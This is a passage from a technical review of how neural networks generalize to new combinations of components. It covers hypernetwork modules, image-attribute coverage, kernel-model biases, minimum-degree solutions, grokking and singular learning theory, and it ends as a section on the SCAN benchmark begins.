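The second and third rows use the same training images, so the difference between them comes from the architecture. In the fourth row, the errors were concentrated where positions were missing. The last row breaks the third condition because similar sprites sit on top of each other and parts of the rear one never show. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A version that drew the sprites with adjustable transparency broke the third condition regardless of the training data but still reached 0.98 on all combinations.

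The most demanding requirement is that the designer know C. Wiedemer and colleagues think this requirement is approximately met for objects in a scene or instruments in a recording, but not for language.

### Adding weights instead of scores

*Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) uses *hypernetworks*, which are networks that produce the weights of other networks, to study tasks made from reusable modules. Each module is a table of weights. A teacher hypernetwork creates a task by adding several of these tables together to get the weights of a small network that performs it. A student then has to learn from that network's behaviour.

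In symbols, if z1 to zM give the strengths of the M modules, Θ1 to ΘM are their weight tables and x is the input, the correct output is

y = Ω·ReLU(z1·Θ1·x + z2·Θ2·x + … + zM·ΘM·x).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final set of weights that all the tasks share. Combining modules adds their weights but not their outputs. For example, with an input of 1 and both modules at full strength, a module with weight 2 outputs 2 and a module with weight −3 outputs 0, so their separate outputs sum to 2. Together, the modules output ReLU(2 − 3) = ReLU(−1) = 0.

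Schug and colleagues prove that if the student is also a hypernetwork, has unlimited data and makes no errors on the training tasks, it recovers the teacher's modules up to a linear transformation. The student's modules may be mixtures of the teacher's, but the student can combine them to perform the same tasks. The number of combinations it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Coverage has to be connected, because otherwise two different teachers can produce the same outputs on every training task but differ on the rest, just as different values of t fit the second grid equally well.

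The student in this theorem has the right structure built in, as do the networks that succeeded in Wiedemer and colleagues' work. Redhardt and colleagues asked whether an ordinary network could succeed without it.

They define a *compositional task family* by a distribution of inputs, a set of modules from which each task uses at most K, and a composition operator that turns each choice of modules and strengths into a task. Besides the limit on program length described in the first section, they require that different choices give different tasks, so that every component makes a difference. In their sense, a network generalizes compositionally if there is a set of training tasks whose number grows more slowly than exponentially in K, and getting those tasks right means getting the whole family right.

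Their main family consists of *hyperteachers*, which follow the formula above with module strengths between 0.5 and 1. The student is a plain multilayer perceptron, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. It receives x and a description of the task, but its design does not reflect that the teacher adds weight tables.

Such a network can at least represent the solution with relatively few neurons. Redhardt and colleagues prove that it can imitate any hyperteacher to within an error ε using on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons, if the teacher's other dimensions stay fixed. A network that stored each of the exponentially many tasks separately would soon be far larger.

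In the proof, the network's first layer computes the weighted sums of the modules, which takes a number of neurons proportional to M. The network must then multiply those sums by the input, which ReLU units cannot do directly. But xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so the network only needs to square numbers, which ReLU units can approximate with straight line segments. With n equal segments between 0 and 1, the error in the square is at most 1/(4n²), so 50 segments reduce it to at most 0.0001. The part of the network that multiplies does not grow with the number of modules.

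The theorem does not show that training will find these weights. Redhardt and colleagues leave that question open and rely on experiments.

### What happened as the number of tasks grew

Redhardt and colleagues varied the number of modules, the number of components per task and the share of tasks held out of training, from an eighth to more than 99 per cent. Performance on the held-out tasks improved with more training tasks. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, as their definition of compositional generalization requires. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, needed fewer training tasks than perceptrons.

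Larger networks also did better when there was enough data, which is slightly surprising because they have more room to memorize. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that training favours simple solutions, and that the general solution becomes relatively simpler as the family grows.

The format of the task description made little difference. With sixteen modules and three components, R² on new tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 whether the description listed the modules, named them in a sentence, scrambled them through another network or gave examples of the task, although the scrambled descriptions required larger networks. The main findings also held in a grid world where each task combined several rewards.

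Scale did not make up for poor coverage, however. Again with sixteen modules and three components, Redhardt and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the training tasks:

- Random and balanced choices worked, as long as coverage was connected and included every module.
- Leaving one module out entirely caused the failures described in the first section.
- Dividing the modules into two groups that never mixed also interfered with generalization.
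- Using a few modules much more often than the others did no harm.
- Using some modules in only one training combination each caused a noticeable drop.

The last case matters because coverage was still connected. In the additive grid, one blue cross was enough to determine every other blue object. Here, the network could memorize its few examples of a rare module using little capacity. If the rule has the assumed form, connected coverage can leave the right answer as the only possible one, but an ordinary network isn't limited to rules of that form.

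Hypernetworks are also not guaranteed to succeed outside the setting of the theorem. In *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026), hypernetworks used a few solved examples to generate small networks for solving one-dimensional puzzles. On new compositions of familiar transformations, almost none of the answers were exactly right, and the few successes mostly involved mirroring and one kind of noise removal. Adding a task label to the hypernetwork's input improved results on familiar tasks but made transfer worse. A hypernetwork can produce suitable weights only if it learns how the puzzles combine, and composing two transformations may not correspond to adding two weight tables.

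### Can one read the components inside the network?

Redhardt and colleagues looked for signs of the right solution in the networks' internal activity. They checked whether components were *linearly decodable*, meaning that a weighted sum of the activity in some layer gives a component's strength. They fitted these sums on the training tasks and tested them on the tasks left out of training.

Decodability accounted for at least 94 per cent of the variation in performance on new tasks across networks that differed in training data. Across networks that differed in size, it accounted for 84 to 93 per cent, depending on the type of task description. When the description consisted of examples, a weighted sum of the raw input could not recover the modules at all, but in successful networks they could be decoded from the third layer with an R² of 0.90.

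They then tested four image generators, FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion, with prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each picture contained all the requested parts. Types of prompt whose components were easier to decode from the generator's activity produced more correct pictures. Decodability accounted for 49 to 76 per cent of the variation in success, depending on the generator.

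This result is harder to interpret. Redhardt and colleagues avoided layers that receive the prompt directly, where decoding would be trivial. But their decoder used activity from several moments in the drawing process, including the last one. If the picture has no melon by then, the decoder will have trouble detecting one. The correlation may therefore partly reflect the objects missing from failed pictures, and may not show that a poor internal representation caused the failure.

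### More images or more combinations?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that more data alone does not make image networks generalize to new combinations, which sounds like the opposite of Redhardt's conclusion.

Their design has two settings, n and k. Each of two attributes, such as colour and shape, has n possible values, and each value appears in k training combinations, so training covers n·k of the n² combinations. With n = 4 and k = 2, their scheme for choosing the combinations gives exactly the first grid above, with its closed loop. The network has to name both attributes of each image. The images also vary in other ways, such as position or background, so one combination can supply thousands of different pictures.

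Uselis and colleagues mostly trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, from scratch. They chose the point in training when the network did best on the test combinations themselves, which made the test generous. With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy was close to 100 per cent on familiar combinations but fell by 27 to 95 per cent on new ones. Recognition of coloured handwritten digits fell by about 78 per cent, but in every collection of images, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3 to 17 per cent. The losses may have been uneven because the networks used the easier attribute as a clue to the harder one.

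Next, they used up to four times as many training images without adding combinations. Accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60 to 80 per cent. In this experiment, however, n was 3 and k was 1, so each colour appeared with only one shape. Colour then predicts shape perfectly, and no number of such images can show the network which label refers to which attribute. The failure to improve is therefore weak evidence about networks in general. In a more informative experiment on photographs of real objects, n was 3 and k was 2, so coverage was connected, and extra images still did not help.

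Training on more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones. With ten digits and ten colours, a ResNet-50 trained on 40 of the 100 combinations was right 66 per cent of the time on the others, while one trained on 80 combinations, with the same total of 60,000 images, reached 95 per cent. Accuracy also rose when the attributes had more possible values, even if each value appeared in the same number of combinations.

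### Two combinations per value

Uselis and colleagues explain these gains by a change in the networks' internal representations. A *linearly factored representation* is the additive rule applied to vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of single scores. The vector for a red ring is the vector for red plus the vector for ring:

u(red ring) = u(red) + u(ring).

When training included less than about 10 per cent of the combinations, the networks did not represent the separate attributes well. Between roughly 25 and 75 per cent, a decoder could read both attributes perfectly, but the networks themselves named only 60 to 80 per cent of new combinations correctly. Above 75 per cent, the representations became close to linearly factored, and accuracy on new combinations passed 90 per cent for most of the image collections.

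The middle stage seems to contradict the close link that Redhardt and colleagues found between decodability and success because the two groups measured decodability differently. Uselis and colleagues fitted their decoder on examples of every combination, including those missing from the network's own training, so it showed only that the information was present. Redhardt and colleagues fitted theirs only on training tasks and tested it on new ones. To pass that test, the network must represent a component the same way in new combinations as in familiar ones, which is much closer to what the network itself needs.

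Uselis and colleagues also prove that if a representation is linearly factored, two combinations per value (k = 2) are enough to construct a classifier that names both attributes correctly in all the other combinations. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. The proof also requires the vectors for the different values to be as independent of one another as possible, so that no mixture of shape vectors resembles a colour vector. The construction averages over many images to remove the effect of position and background, then repeats the calculation from the first grid with vectors in place of scores.

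The statement "two combinations per value suffice" is false for the second grid if taken literally. Every value in that grid also appears in two combinations, yet the data doesn't determine the missing cells. In training, red and blue objects are always crosses or diamonds, and black and green objects never are. A classifier that uses shape to tell the two groups of colours apart therefore gets every training example right but misclassifies a red ring.

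The theorem avoids this problem because its training combinations form a single closed loop, which makes the coverage connected. The proof pairs each value of one attribute with the same-numbered value of the other and with the next one, wrapping around from the last value to the first. It describes the resulting 2n equations as independent, but one is redundant, for the same reason that the eighth score in the first grid was a check. The proof still holds because the vectors for each attribute must also sum to zero, which supplies the missing equation.

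Including each value in two combinations is therefore not enough if the combinations are not connected. When they are connected, one combination can be enough for a value, as it was for blue in the seven-object example.

A second gap in the theorem matters more in practice. The theorem assumes a linearly factored representation, but the ResNets developed one only after training on about three quarters of the combinations. The twenty combinations that are enough to use such a representation were far too few to create it.

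Pretraining might create it instead. Uselis and colleagues tested several existing networks trained on large image collections, including CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. They applied the method from the proof to two combinations per value. On every set of test images, the best network was more than 90 per cent accurate on at least one attribute, but no network was always correct. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation.

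Small classifiers trained on top of these networks all beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and all still benefited from more varied combinations. As the share of combinations in training rose from 25 to 93 per cent, accuracy on a set of abstract shapes rose from 70 to 95 per cent with DINOv2 and from 64 to 84 per cent with CLIP.

### Do the two papers disagree?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the word "scaling". Redhardt and colleagues scale data by adding new combinations of modules, while Uselis and colleagues add more pictures of combinations already in the training data. The hyperteacher experiments also draw fresh inputs throughout training, so they never test a shortage of examples within a task. Both papers are consistent with the view that the number and arrangement of distinct combinations matter more than the number of examples of each.

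The networks also face opposite problems. Redhardt's student networks must produce the right behaviour from a description of the components, while the image networks must identify the components from the finished image. An earlier theorem suggests that identifying the components is harder. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, studied networks with an encoder that turns an image into separate descriptions of its objects and a decoder that redraws the image from them. If the decoder draws each object separately and adds the drawings together, what it has learned extends to new combinations. However, the encoder is not guaranteed to read images of those combinations correctly, even if it reads every training image perfectly.

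The proposed remedy uses the decoder to make new training data. The method shuffles the descriptions of objects from different images, has the decoder draw the resulting scenes, and trains the encoder to recover the descriptions from them. This supplies combinations that were missing from the original images. It works because the decoder already draws those combinations correctly, which again depends on the additive design.

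Size accounts for some of the remaining difference. The image experiments combine two attributes, usually with no more than fourteen values each, while the hyperteacher families contain up to a million tasks. Redhardt's networks also generalized poorly when the family was small. Uselis and colleagues expect images with more than two varying attributes to be harder still, but in the hyperteacher experiments, adding components while keeping the same share of tasks out of training improved generalization, because it also increased the number of training tasks. Testing image networks on three or four attributes at once, with a fixed share of the combinations, would help show whether they improve in the same way.

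### Coverage outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the components and could list every combination. Large natural datasets have many more gaps in the combinations they cover. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images, and found that most pairs never occurred. Even plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent.

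Missing pairs need not be a problem if common words link the rest. "Tiny" occurs with many nouns, and "seat" with many adjectives, so a graph linking words that occur together would probably be connected even though most possible pairs are missing. But the experiments with rare modules suggest that a single thin link may not be enough for an ordinary network to generalize. Adjectives also do not always combine additively with nouns, since melting changes an apple and a piece of cheese in different ways.

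Redhardt and colleagues point to a more basic difficulty. Checking coverage requires knowing the components, but nobody knows the process that generated most real data. A designer can list the colours and shapes in a maze and see that red and cross always occur together. Someone who trains a language model to be honest would first have to decide what the components of honest behaviour are, and find out whether the model divides it up the same way.

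## Which rule does training pick when several fit the data?

A trained network gives an answer even when its training data doesn't cover enough cases to determine one. In the mazes of the first section, training fixed the sum a + b + c but not how it divides among "red", "cross" and "red and cross", so the network's design and the training method must determine the split. Researchers use the term *inductive bias* for a network's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

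### The cheapest way to fit the data

One can calculate the bias exactly for *kernel models*. A kernel model turns each input into a fixed list of features, learns only how much weight to give each feature, and outputs the weighted sum. The kernel measures how similar two inputs' features are, and the output is also a sum over the training examples, each counting in proportion to its similarity to the new input. Very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training behave almost like kernel models. If all the weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the data.

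That is enough to settle the maze. Suppose the model has a feature for each colour, each shape and each pairing of the two. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe such models by the *salience* of their features, meaning the share of an object's representation that each one takes up. If a colour and a shape each have salience S, the pairing has the remaining 1 − 2S. A strong feature needs only a small weight to have a given effect, so producing a value a with a feature of salience S costs a²/S in squared weight. If a red cross is worth 1, training minimizes

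a²/S + b²/S + c²/(1 − 2S), where a + b + c = 1.

The solution is a = b = S and c = 1 − 2S (ignoring any constant that the model adds to every object's score). With S = 0.4, a red ring and a blue cross each score 0.4, so the agent values them equally, and it values red crosses most. If colour were more salient than shape, red would get a larger share than cross.

### What a kernel model can do with a new combination

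Lippl and Stachenfeld study kernel models in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. They prove that on a new input, such a model can only add up values for the components and partial combinations that occurred in training. If the new input is a red ring, for example, the red training examples contribute an amount that depends only on the color red, and the rings contribute an amount that depends only on the ring shape. No training example is both red and a ring, so the total includes no amount specific to that combination.

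For inputs with two components, the model therefore follows an additive rule on every new combination, even though it can memorize any training set. An additive rule is enough for some tasks but not for others that look similar. For example, a model that learns from examples which of two items ranks higher should infer that A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. It can do this by giving each item a rank and subtracting one rank from the other.

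Now suppose that A, B and C belong to one hidden group and D, E and F to another, and that the model has to judge whether two items belong to the same group. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *transitive equivalence*. If A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C are all new pairs, an additive model must obey

score(A, C) + score(D, F) = score(A, F) + score(D, C),

because both sides add the same four values. The pairs on the left belong together, so their scores should be positive. The pairs on the right do not, so their scores should be negative. No choice of values can satisfy both demands.

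With three components, the model can also solve a task in which one component determines which of the others matters. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *context dependence*. Suppose a cue determines whether to judge an object by colour or by shape. Red and blue count as "yes" colours, and crosses and diamonds as "yes" shapes. Even if a black cross is new, black has appeared with the colour cue and cross has appeared with the shape cue. The model can attach the right answers to those two pairs and give zero to a colour under the shape cue or a shape under the colour cue. The sum is then correct for a black cross, "no" under the colour cue and "yes" under the shape cue. A kernel model can solve this task, but only if each cue has appeared with each colour and shape. If a second cue also means "judge by colour" but has never appeared with black, the model cannot transfer what it learned from the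 original cue.

### Why the right rule comes out too weak

Training does not always find the right rule, even when the model can express it. In one task, each input has two components that each stand for a whole number from −4 to 4, and the correct output is their sum. Training includes every pair with at least one number from a chosen set of p numbers. If the set contains only 0 (p = 1), training includes 17 of the 81 pairs. As in the previous section's example with all the red objects and all the crosses, the additive rule determines every missing sum.

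The kernel model nevertheless gets the missing sums wrong, all in the same proportion. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that its output is m times the correct answer, where

m = pS/(1 + (p − 2)S).

The formula comes from the same cost calculation as in the maze. A number v outside the chosen set appears in p training pairs, once with each chosen number. The model can attribute a part m·v to the number itself and make up the rest, (1 − m)·v, separately in each of the p pairings. The cost is

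(m·v)²/S + p·((1 − m)·v)²/(1 − 2S).

This is smallest when m/S = p(1 − m)/(1 − 2S), which rearranges to the formula. The chosen numbers drop out because the theorem assumes they average zero. On a new pair, the values attached to the training pairings are missing, so the output is too small.

| Salience S of each number | m when p = 1 | m when p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no pairing features) | 1 | 1 |
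| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

With S = 0.4 and p = 1, the model's answer to 3 + 3 is 4. With p = 4, it is about 5.3. A larger p helps because a value attached to a number applies to every pairing that includes it, while a correction applies to only one pairing. It makes no difference whether the new numbers lie between the chosen ones or beyond them.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this failure a *memorization leak*. Depth makes it worse in random networks that learn no features. Adding ReLU layers moves S towards zero, and the model becomes a table of memorized pairs.

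Pairing features can also be useful, because real rules have exceptions. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) analyses rankings in which some pairs break the order. A kernel model without pairing features ranks new pairs well but cannot learn the exceptions, while a model with only pairing features memorizes the exceptions but does not generalize. With some mixtures of pairing and other features, a model can both generalize and learn the exceptions.

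### When a cue almost gives the answer away

The context task can fail in a different way. Suppose training leaves out every object with a "no" colour and a "yes" shape, such as a black cross.

| Object | Answer under the colour cue | Answer under the shape cue |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | yes | yes |
| Red ring | yes | no |
| Black ring | no | no |
| Black cross (never in training) | no | yes |

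If each row represents the same number of objects, the colour cue goes with "yes" in two thirds of the training examples, and the shape cue goes with "no" in two thirds. A model could ignore the object and answer "yes" to the colour cue and "no" to the shape cue. It would be right on two thirds of the training examples and wrong on all the missing objects.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found that kernel models got either all or none of the missing cases right. They succeeded only when pairings of two components were salient enough relative to single components. The models that failed put large values on the cue alone and on full three-part combinations, which means they had learned the shortcut and memorized the training examples that contradicted it. This *shortcut bias* arises because training favors small weights, and one value for the cue handles many examples at once.

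The size of the gap in training coverage matters a lot. Each feature in the actual experiment had six values, three for each answer, so the missing quarter of the table contained nine pairings per cue. When training left out only four of those nine pairings, the cue predicted 56 per cent of the answers, and a much wider range of models generalized correctly.

### Do trained networks make the same mistakes?

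Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on convolutional networks, residual networks (deeper convolutional networks with connections that skip layers) and vision transformers. They replaced each component with pictures from one category, using handwritten digits for the convolutional networks and small photographs for the others. All three kinds of network learned new features during training, so the theorems did not strictly apply.

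On the addition task, all three kinds of network gave answers to new combinations that were roughly proportional to the correct sums but too small. In the convolutional networks, placing the digits closer together made the internal representation depend more on pairings, and the answers shrank further, as the theory predicts. Distance also had this effect in the other two, though it was slight in vision transformers. Larger training sets generally reduced the shrinkage.

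On the context task, all three networks scored above chance when the gap in coverage was small and below chance when the cue predicted two thirds of the training answers. A network that had learned nothing would have scored about 50 per cent, so the below-chance scores suggest that the networks were consistently applying the wrong rule.

The theory predicts the direction of these errors better than their size. In the convolutional networks, salience changed substantially during training, and the shrinkage did not follow the formula exactly. Plain fully connected networks added perfectly when the chosen numbers were −4 and 4 and every new pair lay between them, although the formula predicts errors in that case too.

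Networks that learn features can also overcome the additive limit. A small ReLU network trained from very small initial weights solved transitive equivalence, while the same network with large initial weights behaved like a kernel model and failed. In the successful network, each unit had identical weights for items in the same group, so what the network learned about A–B and B–C also applied to A–C. Convolutional networks partly succeeded when the two digits in the image were far enough apart, but not when they were on top of each other.

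### A preference for low degree

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) removed an entire region of possible inputs from training and recorded what networks computed there. Their inputs are lists of values that are each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs equals a sum of products, such as x + 2xy. The *degree* of a product is the number of inputs in it.

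In this example, the input x is 1 if an object is red and −1 otherwise, and the input y is 1 if it is a cross and −1 otherwise. The correct output is x·y. The training data includes every kind of object except those that are neither red nor crosses.

| x | y | Correct output x·y | Alternative x + y − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (never in training) | 1 | −3 |

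Both x·y and x + y − 1 fit the training data perfectly, but only x·y multiplies the two inputs. Abbe and colleagues found that transformers learned something very close to x + y − 1. That function gives −3 on the missing objects, a value the correct output never takes.

They call such a solution the *minimum-degree interpolator*. Among all the functions that fit the training data, it puts the least possible weight on the longest products, then on the next longest, and so on. The bias can change an answer qualitatively. Suppose a network learns to report the majority of three votes, but voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in training. The minimum-degree solution is

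(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − x1·x3 − x2·x3)/2.

The rule gives the right result for every vote in training. But if voters 1 and 2 then vote no and voter 3 votes yes, it gives +1, so yes wins with only one vote.

Abbe and colleagues prove that a model with random fixed features and a suitable activation function approaches the minimum-degree solution as the number of inputs grows. The reason is again the size of the weights each solution needs. With d inputs, giving a product of k of them a coefficient of 1 takes a sum of squared weights on the order of d^k, because the random features represent such products only weakly. For d = 15, ignoring constant factors, this sum is about 225 for x·y and about 15 + 15 + 1 = 31 for x + y − 1. Abbe and colleagues also prove versions of the result for two kinds of linear network in which one input never changes during training.

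When an input never changes in training, the network can replace it with a constant. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that a minimum-degree solution never depends on such an input, so it must fail to generalize whenever the correct rule depends on that input.

Outside these theorems, the bias toward low-degree solutions varies in strength. Networks with four hidden layers learned a mixture of the low-degree solution and the correct one, and large learning rates could increase the correct part. The bias also weakened when the task had few irrelevant inputs. In one test, a transformer had to learn a product of four inputs, one of which was held fixed during training. It almost learned the full product when there were no other inputs, but not when the researchers added a few irrelevant ones.

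They also tried a transformer in which each position can use only earlier ones, as in most language models, but without the usual position markers. For two of the eight placements of the relevant inputs, it gave the correct product about half the weight. With the markers restored, the correct product got at most 17 per cent of the weight for any placement.

The preference for low degree helps explain why networks struggle with longer problems. Suppose the target is the product of 15 inputs, and training includes only examples with at most r inputs equal to −1. A function of degree r then fits all the examples. When Abbe and colleagues made r smaller, their networks learned less of the full product.

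They also used the bias to help training by starting with examples with few −1s and adding the others in stages, so that each stage required slightly longer products. A network trained this way learned the product of 30 inputs, which the same network did not learn from 100,000 examples in random order.

### From memorizing to calculating

The biases so far concern the solution at the end of training. In grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022, the solution changes during training. A network fits its training data early but does badly on new examples for a long time, then abruptly improves on them.

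In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The training set contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data and then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

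The researchers worked out how the final network does the calculation. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because turning the hand by 270° and then by 150° makes 420°, which points to the same place as 60°. The network does much the same. It represents each number by the sines and cosines of angles at five different frequencies. It then computes the angles of the sum with identities such as

cos(u + v) = cos u·cos v − sin u·sin v.

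The network gives each possible answer a score that is highest when the answer's angles match. Performance dropped to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output, and improved slightly when they removed everything else.

Once researchers knew what to look for, they could track the general "clock" method before it affected test accuracy. The network memorized the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the clock method grew steadily stronger, but accuracy on new pairs did not change. This gradual strengthening led to a sudden improvement in accuracy only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized answers disappeared.

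*Weight decay*, a common addition to training that continually shrinks all the weights, seems to cause the change. Memorizing and calculating both fit the training pairs, but calculating does so with smaller weights. According to *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the overall size of the weights typically fell to 42 per cent of its earlier value between memorization and generalization. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, less weight decay made the delay longer, and networks without weight decay or another form of regularization did not grok.

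The amount of data also matters, because memorizing more pairs takes more resources, while the clock method takes the same resources for any number of pairs. With enough data, the delay before the network generalizes disappears. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20 per cent of the pairs for addition modulo 97, because networks trained on larger shares generalized without a long period of memorizing.

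This process can also reverse. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), networks that had reached perfect accuracy lost the general method when they were trained further on a small part of the data, an effect the paper calls *ungrokking*. With 800 to 1,000 examples, these networks still got about 70 per cent of new cases right, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to do as well. The outcome therefore depends partly on where training starts, and the paper concludes that the idea of a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

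The learning rate can change which rule a network learns from the same data. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) describes networks trained on the same 3,225 pairs for addition modulo 127. The networks found the general solution with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but memorized the training pairs with a rate of 0.005.

### When a worse fit is more probable

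*Singular learning theory*, developed by Sumio Watanabe, deals with solutions that may not fit the data equally well. It describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of settling on one set. The distribution it starts with is the *prior*. After n examples, it has shifted probability towards the weights that predicted those examples well, and the new distribution is the *posterior*.

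The probability of a region of weights depends on how well its best point fits and on how much of the region fits almost as well. The volume of weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the best point's loss usually shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller, where λ is called the *local learning coefficient*.

Suppose a network has two weights, w1 and w2. If the loss is w1², only w1 has to be near zero, so the volume of weight settings with loss below ε shrinks like √ε, and λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/2. If the loss is w1² + w2², both weights have to be near zero, so the volume shrinks like ε and λ is 1. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many settings of the weights produce nearly the same performance.

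With n examples, the data can hardly detect extra loss below about 1/n. The volume that counts is therefore about (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ·log n. Adding the cost of imperfect fit gives

−log(probability of a region) ≈ n·L + λ·log n,

up to smaller terms and a constant that is the same for every region. L is the average loss at the region's best point, and log is the natural logarithm.

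Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use this result to argue that training may simplify human values. They compare a simple, less accurate solution U with a complex, more accurate solution V. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

log(probability of U / probability of V) ≈ (λ_V − λ_U)·log n − (L_U − L_V)·n.

The simple solution is more probable as long as this is positive, which means that

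n/log n < (λ_V − λ_U)/(L_U − L_V).

The right-hand side is the gap in complexity divided by the gap in loss. If the complexity gap is 10 and the loss gap is 0.01, the ratio is 1,000, and n/log n reaches 1,000 near n = 9,100.

| Examples n | Advantage of the simple solution | Advantage of the accurate solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 × 6.9 = 69 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | simple |
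| 5,000 | 10 × 8.5 = 85 | 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 | simple |
| 9,100 | 10 × 9.1 = 91 | 0.01 × 9,100 = 91 | about equal |
| 20,000 | 10 × 9.9 = 99 | 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 | accurate |

These are differences in log probability, so the preference is overwhelming except near the switch. A loss gap of 0.01 could arise if the simple solution has one extra unit of loss on an exception that appears in one of every hundred examples. If the exception were ten times rarer, the switch would come near n = 117,000.

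If the two solutions fit equally well, there is no switch, and the odds in favour of the simple one keep growing with n, as about n^(λ_V − λ_U). The rival goals in the maze fit equally well, so more data from the same mazes would make a Bayesian learner more confident in whichever goal has the lowest λ, even if that goal is not the intended one.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen and colleagues applied the theory to grokking. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 and estimated λ from the training data alone. The estimate rose and then fell as accuracy on new pairs improved, as expected if the network was moving from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler general one.

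Their formulas support this picture less clearly than their measurements do. For networks with K hidden units doing addition modulo p, the formula for the general solution gives λ = K(3p − 1)/2. For memorization, λ is at most pK/2, which is smaller. These values are not directly comparable, because the memorization formula assumes the first layer is frozen. The general solution could also have a lower λ than its formula gives if it effectively uses only some of the units.

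A larger limitation is that the theory as a whole does not directly describe ordinary training. The Bayesian result compares solutions as the number of examples grows, but in grokking the data stays fixed and only training time increases. Cullen and colleagues warn against treating the two as the same. Gradient descent also follows one path from one starting point and may never reach the most probable region. Its random fluctuations can make it resemble sampling from a posterior, but no one has proved a full connection. In the addition experiments, the results depended on the learning rate and starting point, which shows that these differences matter in practice.

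### Where the four accounts agree and conflict

In all four accounts, training picks the solution that minimizes some quantity. For kernel models, low-degree functions and grokking, that quantity is closely tied to the size of the weights. In singular learning theory, it is how precisely the weights have to be set.

On the maze, the kernel model and the minimum-degree rule give similar answers. The minimum-degree solution splits the credit for a red cross equally between red and cross and gives none to the pairing, so a red ring scores 0.5. The kernel model with S = 0.4 gives it 0.4. The two disagree more about addition. A sum already has the lowest possible degree, so the minimum-degree rule predicts correct answers on new pairs, while the kernel model with S = 0.4 and p = 1 predicts values two thirds as large as the correct ones. The predictions differ because Abbe and colleagues consider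 very large numbers of inputs, which penalize products so heavily that the memorization leak vanishes, while Lippl and Stachenfeld calculate the leak for a fixed number of inputs.

Neither of these accounts explains the clock method. A network that scores each possible answer by adding one value for the first number and one for the second cannot get every sum right modulo 113. The network has to build new features, as it does for transitive equivalence.

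The accounts also differ on which rules count as simple. A preference for short programs, as in Furman's hypothesis, would favour the product of 15 inputs, which takes one line of code to compute, while a bias towards low degree would disfavour it. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a preference for short descriptions would often suit reasoning tasks better, and propose changing the architecture, the data or the training method to encourage it.

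Training can also approach a general solution first and later move to one that memorizes. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) in which this happened with transformers that had to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) finds a similar order in kernel models as the number of training examples grows, with low-degree parts of the solution coming first and memorization later.

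Singular learning theory can accommodate both orders. In modular addition, the memorizing and general solutions both fit the training data, so training should eventually favor the general one because it is simpler. In the linear task, the memorizing solution is more complex but fits the training data better, so training should favor it once there is enough data. Whether longer training helps a network generalize therefore depends on whether the general rule fits the training data as well as the alternatives do.

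## How well do language models combine known skills in new ways?

Researchers cannot check which combinations a large language model has seen, because its training text is vast and usually private. The first tests of composition in language avoided this problem by using networks trained from scratch on small artificial languages. Much of the best recent work uses this approach again, because a high score on a public test cannot show whether a model combined skills or memorized the combination.

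### A verb the network has seen only alone

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes three jumps, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read and write one item at a time, and tried 180 designs on each split of the commands into training and test sets.

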